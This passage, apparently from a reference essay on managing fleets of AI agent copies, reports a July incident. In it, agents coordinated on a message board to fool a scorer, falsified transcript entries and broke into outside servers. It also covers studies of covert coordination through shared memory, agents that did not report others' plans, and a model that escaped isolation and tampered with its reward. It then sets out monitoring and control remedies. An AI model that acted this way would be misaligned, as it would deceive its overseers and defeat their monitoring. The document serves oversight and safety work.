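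The investigators had records of slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents falsified entries to deceive the automated scorer and very rarely reasoned about deceiving people, though a false record also misleads people.

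There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. These copies made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

It is also unclear how much the coordination achieved. METR believes the agents reached some results that none could have reached alone, partly because of the experiments in which agents risked their own tasks. But by 13 July they had found no general way to fool the scorer, and some of their projects were based on mistaken ideas about how the system worked.

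### Coordination through shared memory

The agents on the board knew they were writing to one another. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would also use each other's work without being told that other agents existed. They gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store for intermediate results, which the instructions described as part of each agent's own workspace.

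Two of the four agents needed information from each other to complete their task. In one case, the first had a number whose digits add up to 39 and the second a number whose digits add up to 34. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither could see the other's number, so each had to save its own sum and read the other's. The researchers ran 50 groups for each model and set-up. One researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description without seeing the original system.

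| Set-up for GPT-6 Astra | Both agents correct, original version | Both agents correct, rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with a reminder to check it again | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Private store for each agent, with the reminder | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Shared store, without the reminder | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The reminder was an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". All the agents that needed a partner's result looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. Nearly all of those given the reminder looked again after their partner had saved its result, while none of the others did. An operator could easily add such a sentence to make copies more careful and, without changing any weights, cause them to coordinate throughout the fleet.

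In the main experiment, agents read something another agent had written in all 50 groups with GPT-5.4, but in only 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed mainly because some rarely saved their intermediate results. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 solved the problem in 48 of 50 groups in one version and all 50 in the other. A model that never coordinates when tested with its own copies might therefore do so when it shares a store with a model that saves more of its results.

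Abrahamsson and colleagues don't claim that the agents meant to cooperate. The entries didn't show who wrote them, so an agent could have mistaken its partner's sum for its own earlier work. The task also named both values, which made them easy to recognise in the store. With different wording, GPT-6 Astra's success fell to 13 of 50 groups. The experiment does show that agents can combine their work without writing anything that looks like a message. A reviewer who searched these stores for signs of a plan would have found only entries such as "C_A = 39". In the backup example, the note about broken checks would look like any other tip about the job.

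### Copies that reason alike

Copies can sometimes coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who can't communicate often choose an option that stands out, called a focal point, because each expects the others to notice it too. If 500 copies have to pick the same hour, midnight is a better guess than 3:40. Copies of one model should be good at this, since what stands out to one will probably stand out to the others.

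Superrationality, an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, applies when each copy would rather leave a risk to the others. Suppose people sometimes investigate a false report and withdraw the copy that sent it. A copy that treats the others' choices as fixed will keep quiet and hope they send enough reports. A superrational copy assumes the others reason exactly as it does and will reach the same conclusion. On that assumption, either all of them send the report or none does, so it chooses whichever is better for the copies as a group.

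Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of 13 models play games once, without communicating, and told them only that the other players ran the same model. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, and −1 the worst. A score of 0 meant that the copies did only as well as at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its choice alone. (If a game had several suitable equilibria, the researchers used the least favourable.)

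In games with two players, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven types. GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four, and scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. These results partly match what superrational players would achieve, but models may also cooperate because training has made them cooperative in general. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't compare these games with games against a different model, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

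Similar reasoning helps copies match but not take different roles. When the players had to choose different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same choice. Groups also had difficulty, with nearly all scores at or below 0 in games with four to six copies and three possible actions. The researchers left the two strongest models out of these games because of the cost, so it is unknown whether they would also fail.

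Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that even matching can be difficult. In one of their nine small games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp to tell the second player which it is. The second player then guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 points for a right guess or loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to show the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Using the lamp earns 10 points if both players agree on what it means, but a random guess earns 0 on average.

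Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with its own copies because it consistently lit the lamp for a cat. It did badly with other models, and in one game GPT-5.2 took the lamp to mean a dog. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games even with their own copies. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was identical to it, it chose to show the animal in about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent. Instead, it lit the lamp whatever the animal was, as if its copy would still understand.

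Hayler and colleagues also tried newer models than these and found no steady improvement or decline. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often when they had more time to reason, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed it much less often than GPT-5.2. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made a bigger difference, reducing failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. An operator therefore can't rely on copies coordinating poorly, because a paragraph in their standing instructions can change how well they coordinate.

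At present, coordination by reasoning alone looks much less dangerous than coordination through messages or shared memory. It works best for simple acts in which every copy does the same thing, such as sending a report at midnight. A plan that gives copies different roles, like the attack on Hugging Face, would be very hard to carry out this way. Developers can easily test for this kind of coordination by separately asking a few hundred fresh copies which hour they would choose to send the report.

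### A test score and a lasting aim

One can object that the July incident is weak evidence of how a fleet would behave during ordinary work. The agents were pursuing a test score, many had impossible tasks, and their assignment was to break into software. The main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the servers turned out to be unrelated to the programs it was trying to replace. METR found no plan to keep operating after the test or to resist retraining.

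This is a fair limit on what the incident proves, and it makes part of the correction easier, since developers can repair the broken tasks. But the agents didn't need a lasting aim to do serious damage. They had different tasks but met the same obstacle, which was enough to bring hundreds of them together within days. Copies in ordinary work also meet shared obstacles, such as a slow check or a permission that none of them has. Some agents also gave up their chance of passing to help the others, although many of them thought they had little chance left. That is more than an operator would expect from copies that cared only about their own scores.

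### Whether copies would report one another

If a plan needs 500 copies, any one of them could report it. If each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 39 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it is 99.3 per cent. Large joint acts could therefore be easier to detect than small ones, and the fraction observed could be close to 1 even if the monitoring is poor.

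In July, no agent alerted people to what the others were doing. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it, but none tried. Some thought it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one, and some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were in charge. METR's evidence doesn't show whether they would have reported the attack if they'd had an obvious way to.

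Having more copies also doesn't make a report more likely if they all make the same decision. If every copy reports in one situation out of 100 and none report in the other 99, the chance of a report is 1 per cent, whether the plan involves five copies or 500. Developers can test for this by showing fresh copies many different plans, giving them a working way to contact a person, and counting how many do so for each plan. They should count refusals separately, because a copy that refuses without telling anyone leaves the others free to carry out the plan.

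## Remedies and how to choose among them

Retraining changes the model, but an operator can also change the conditions in which the copies work. The table lists eight remedies by what they change.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe more | Raises the observed fraction (q) | Computing power and reviewers' time | Failures that nobody recognises, or of which one is too many |
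| Stop the affected use at the first sighting and repair it later | Cuts the part of the correction delay (L) in which copies can still fail | Lost work, including after false alarms | Failures that go unnoticed for weeks or do their damage in minutes |
| Release fewer changes at once | Lowers the arrival rate (λ) | Slower improvement | Faults that come from new work or from copies' notes |
| Limit the number of copies, or what each may do | Lowers N, or the harm of the worst decision (h) | Work the copies could have done | Limits that someone has set up wrongly or that copies get round |
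| Run different models side by side | Lowers the correlation between failures (r) | More sets of faults to find and correct | Errors that the models share |
| Separate the copies and their memories | Removes ways to coordinate | Copies can't use one another's work | A shared resource that nobody thought of |
| Keep some audits out of training | Preserves an honest measure of what remains | Useful training material goes unused | Accidental leaks into training |
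| Find root causes before resuming | Makes it likelier that a correction lasts | Weeks or months of delay | Faults with many causes, or that investigators can't reproduce |

### Observing more and stopping sooner

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to monitor more of the work its models do with tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company with a fixed supply of processors would have to shrink a fleet of 1,000 copies to about 830 to make room for the monitoring.

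More alerts help only if reviewers take them seriously. In the database fleet, about ten of the 100,000 decisions a day wrongly delete a table. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one sound decision in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones, so reviewers would soon expect every alert to be false.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings as false positives. As a result, flawed reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and scoring programs on which a model trains) stayed in training for longer than necessary. An operator whose staff dismiss real alerts would gain more from a more accurate monitor, or from a second review of dismissed alerts, than from a monitor that flags more.

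An operator can also respond before anyone understands the fault, by stopping the use in which it appeared. In the database fleet, this means blocking every copy from deleting tables but letting them continue their other work. In the earlier example, 400 of the 100,000-copy fleet's 410 weekly failures happened while developers were preparing corrections. If the operator had stopped the affected use each time someone noticed a new failure mode, only about ten failures a week would have remained. But with two new modes a week and two weeks to correct each one, four kinds of work would be suspended at any given time. An operator could accept that in a fleet that does 100 kinds of work, but not in one that does five.

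The automatic stop also has to work. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot in September, the run should have ended automatically but didn't, which left OpenAI's staff unsure whether they should stop it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job. The software that runs the model checks each job's identifier with Control Room before it produces any output for that job. Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains why OpenAI put the switch there. Researchers write the code for their own experiments and change it often, whereas all research use of the models passes through a few central programs. If Control Room breaks down, the models produce nothing, as Raj (2026)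 reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. This rule at first covered only frontier research, with the rest due to follow within days, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to stop a job after a person or a monitoring program decides to stop it. OpenAI's August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and give staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they have to pause the activity. In July, the agents' message board took hours to grow, so a stop within an hour would probably have prevented most of what followed, but a monitor would have had to recognise the first request for help as a problem. A fast stop would not have helped with the Australian health portal, because OpenAI identified that intrusion only weeks later.

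CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. The experiment's own program may also keep running after the model stops producing output. For example, if a copy has already started a script that deletes tables, cutting off the copy won't stop the script.

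### Fewer changes and tighter limits

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and flaws were appearing faster than it could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using.

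The benefit of such a freeze is hard to measure. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic suspects that its work on the environments prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it missed contributed to these three.

Small changes are also easier to undo. In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and lost only three days of training.

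Operators who buy a model from someone else can update 50 of their 1,000 copies first. This limits any fault that appears at once to those 50, but a trial in November will miss a fault triggered only by a date in January.

A developer can also refuse to release a version, which keeps the failure modes peculiar to that version out of customers' fleets. In September, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

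Holding back versions does not address failure modes that come from new customers or from copies' own notes. Limiting what copies can do protects against those too, including the ones nobody has found. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

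Anthropic's July incidents show how such a limit can fail. Anthropic had relied largely on one barrier, the lack of internet access in an outside tester's environment, but someone had left access open by mistake. The models' instructions wrongly said they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. Anthropic now asks testers to check the barrier before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close supervision. It also asks them to write limits as instructions that still apply when a barrier fails, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as statements like "You do not have internet access."

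Limiting the number of copies reduces the total harm and rules out acts that need more copies than the fleet has. It also reduces the useful work the fleet can do, so most operators will want to know when the fleet can safely grow.

### A rule for growing a fleet

The following rule is this reference's own. Suppose N copies have run for t days without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the whole fleet has fewer than 3/t serious failures a day. Twice as many copies doing the same work could have up to 6/t a day. Over the next t′ days, the operator should therefore allow for up to

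6t′/t

expected failures. The table applies this to the first 30 days after doubling.

| Clean days before doubling | Expected failures in the next 30 days, at most |
|---|---|
| 30 | 6 |
| 90 | 2 |
| 180 | 1 |
| 365 | 0.5 |
| 1,800 | 0.1 |

If each failure costs 200 dollars to repair, an operator with one clean month risks about 1,200 dollars by doubling its fleet and can go ahead. If a single failure would destroy the company's records, even 0.1 expected failures in a month is a lot, and it takes almost five years without a failure to show that the number would be that low after doubling. Keeping the fleet at its present size would require 900 clean days by the same standard. If people would recognise only half of the failures, the five years become almost ten. A clean record alone therefore can't justify doubling a fleet whose failures are grave.

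Later doublings take less time than the first because a larger fleet collects experience faster. An operator who accepts one expected failure a month needs 180 days without a failure before the first doubling and another 90 before each one after that. The fleet could grow from 1,000 copies to 8,000 in about a year. Any change to the model or its work restarts the count, at least for the failures the change could affect.

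Counting attempts as well as completed failures can greatly shorten the wait. Suppose a copy can't carry out the grave act without passing an approval step that stops at least 99 attempts in 100. After t days without an attempt, the expected number of completed failures is then a hundred times smaller, and 18 clean days are enough to reach 0.1. The operator could show that the approval step is this reliable by making 300 varied test attempts and seeing every one stopped. Each of these two bounds holds with 95 per cent confidence, so the operator can have at least 90 per cent confidence in both.

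The rule doesn't cover shared triggers that haven't occurred yet, or acts that need more copies than the smaller fleet had. Before doubling the fleet, the operator should test fresh copies for both, as described in the last two sections.

### Making copies less alike and less connected

Running a different model in half of a fleet may protect those copies from a trigger that makes the others fail, but it adds a second set of failure modes to find. The two models should also have different origins, because models built on the same base may share faults. For example, OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base as the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so those models may share its faults.

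Models from different developers also share many errors, but running them side by side can still prevent many failures. An operator can often get much of the benefit by using a second model only to check the riskiest actions.

To prevent coordination, an operator can give each copy its own memory, which worked in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues. But the copies then also lose access to each other's useful notes, so each one has to learn separately, for example, that a certain supplier sends its invoices as images. A compromise is to let copies share notes only after a person or a separate program has reviewed them.

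Separation fails if copies find a shared resource that nobody thought of as a way to communicate. In July, they used a store of software packages. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security. Operators also need logs that copies can't alter, since some of the July agents falsified entries in their transcripts. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend storage in which nobody can change existing records, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

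### Audits that stay out of training

A held-out audit takes few resources to run, but developers have to avoid training on what it finds. They can also train by accident on signals they meant to exclude. Anthropic discovered that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to reward or penalise models for their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid. OpenAI made a similar mistake and published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

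OpenAI's guidelines now recommend that automatic graders not see a model's reasoning at all. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training environments, it adapted the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. More simply, an operator can search the training material for cases from the audit before each round of retraining.

### Finding the cause before resuming

To find a cause, investigators replay the failure and change one thing at a time. In the database fleet, they might remove a note from the copy's memory, reword its instructions or rename the table, and run 100 fresh copies after each change. If removing the note cuts deletions from 60 in 100 to 2 in 100, the note is probably the cause and the developers do not need to change the weights.

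Finding out why training produced a disposition takes much more work. Anthropic suspected that training in environments that rewarded cheating had led its models to take harmful shortcuts. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training and several released models did not misbehave as much.

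The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause such behaviour, which nobody could have learned by repairing a network setting. It doesn't show how much these flaws contributed to the July incidents, because Anthropic had removed many of them from the mixture its released models trained on. Anthropic also points to other causes, including the false statement about internet access and a fictional target with the same name as a real website.

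METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, and it wants companies to investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these investigations to establish what motivated the misbehaviour, which training runs reinforced it, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. It wants independent researchers to lead them or at least review them thoroughly. The researchers would need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

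METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its six-day investigation of the July attack was much narrower and left out OpenAI's internal investigation process, according to the text that beSpacific (2026) reproduced. Few operators could fully investigate every failure, and doing so for common, harmless ones would be a waste. But they can keep good records. Aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, and investigators can later look for patterns across them.

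### Pauses and safety cases in 2026

Developers paused or delayed training at least four times in the second half of 2026. IT之家's Chinese-language article *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of OpenAI's September pause. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes Anthropic's delay, which the company announced at the end of November.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What the developer did meanwhile |
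|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Strengthened research systems and extended monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | Built a monitor for those environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Tightened security and cut off internet access |
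| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work |

The first three pauses followed incidents, while Anthropic says its November delay did not. Most of the work during these pauses went into barriers and monitoring, which a company can improve in weeks. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was long enough to cut off internet access, but probably too short for the kind of investigation METR describes. The changes made a second escape by the same route less likely, but we can't tell from them whether the model would still have looked for a way out.

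OpenAI's proposal of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, goes further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases for decisions about both development and deployment.

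卜淑情's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the process would work:

1. The training team sets out why its alignment training, its isolation of the model and its monitoring are good enough.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
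4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, a prepared plan pauses every run that depends on it.
6. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

Under the guidelines, developers should also record everything they use a model for, such as producing training data or scoring other models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If the model turns out to be misaligned, they can find and remove its influence on later models. This directly addresses the danger in EleutherAI's model, where misbehaviour reproduces itself.

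By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. However, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, so an operator would have to write its own case, listing the claims on which the fleet's safety depends. For the database fleet, one claim might be that no copy can open the backup store. If anyone finds a backup password in a copy's notes, that claim is false, and all work that relied on it should stop. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, and doubling the fleet from 1,000 copies to 2,000 would change that context, so the operator would need to revise the case first.

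### Cost, competition and self-assessment

These measures take a lot of time and staff. Besides its delays, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features for a time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that safety cases and monitoring slow a company down but considers them well worth it, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. EleutherAI goes further and concludes that companies spend far too little on safety, because in its model detection and repair would have to be three to six times as effective.

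For an ordinary operator, the comparison is often simple. The table-deleting fault costs about 2,000 dollars a day in repairs, so blocking deletions is worthwhile if the resulting untidy databases cost the company less. Stopping only what is unsafe also keeps the cost down. After the July attack, OpenAI assessed its paused research jobs one by one and let the safe ones resume.

Competition is a more serious objection for the companies that build the models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A careless company could overtake a cautious one that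 pauses, which would leave the world no safer.

Both companies reply that the rules should apply to everyone. OpenAI proposes shared standards that would require a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time its models pass a new level of ability. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments before training and lets regulators block training. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Until such rules exist, each pause depends on a company's willingness to bear the cost alone. Altman argues that companies shouldn't wait for legislation, and the pauses of 2026 show that they can act without it for at least a few weeks.

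Mowshowitz doubts this is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how developers build it. Mowshowitz's reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low for future systems, and that a company that tries to lead by example also makes other companies go faster.

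Companies also judge their own work. OpenAI's dissenting report comes from a colleague on the same team, and the leaders who hold the vetoes work for a company that loses money when they use them. OpenAI wants to base its shared thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code and that outsiders can't check them.

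The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an internal review can stop a product. But Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that was profitable and popular but unsafe. Anthropic is planning an independent review of its July incidents with METR, and OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to check a safety case. Outside reviewers would answer this objection well if they can run the models themselves and publish what they find. A smaller operator can at least make sure that the person who approves more copies doesn't have a budget that depends on them.

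### Which remedy to try first

The table goes from the most urgent problem to the least. If several apply, the operator should start with the highest.

| Diagnosed problem | First remedy | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A copy could do something that nobody can undo | Take away the permission | Count attempts before giving any of it back |
| Copies are passing on plans or ways round the rules | Stop them, close the shared channel and clear what it holds | Retrain, then test fresh copies in groups |
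| One situation makes nearly every copy fail | Stop that use in the whole fleet | Have a different model check that kind of work |
| Reports have fallen, but a held-out audit shows as much damage as before | Stop training on the monitor's findings | Return to the earlier weights and try another method |
| A corrected failure comes back, perhaps in another form | Find the cause before resuming that use | Test the new correction in different settings |
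| Failure modes do most of their damage before anyone notices them | Observe more | Check which alerts staff have dismissed |
| Failure modes do most of their damage during the correction | Stop the affected use at the first sighting | Speed up diagnosis and retraining |
| The list of uncorrected failure modes keeps growing | Hold back new versions and new work | Correct the worst ones first |

The first three problems can cause most of their harm before any correction is ready, so the operator has to act before knowing the cause. The next two show that corrections aren't working, and more retraining of the same kind could hide the fault further. The last three concern speed and capacity, which the operator can work on while the fleet keeps running, as long as each failure is easy to repair.

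Suppose an engineer discovers that the database copies' password also opens the backup store. In the same week, the list of uncorrected failure modes reaches 40, and a manager wants to buy a better monitor. The engineer should change the password that afternoon, then postpone the new version due on Monday, because it would probably add to the list. The monitor can wait until the logs show whether people are noticing failures too late. If most of the 40 were noticed after only a few failures each, the money would do more good spent on repairs.
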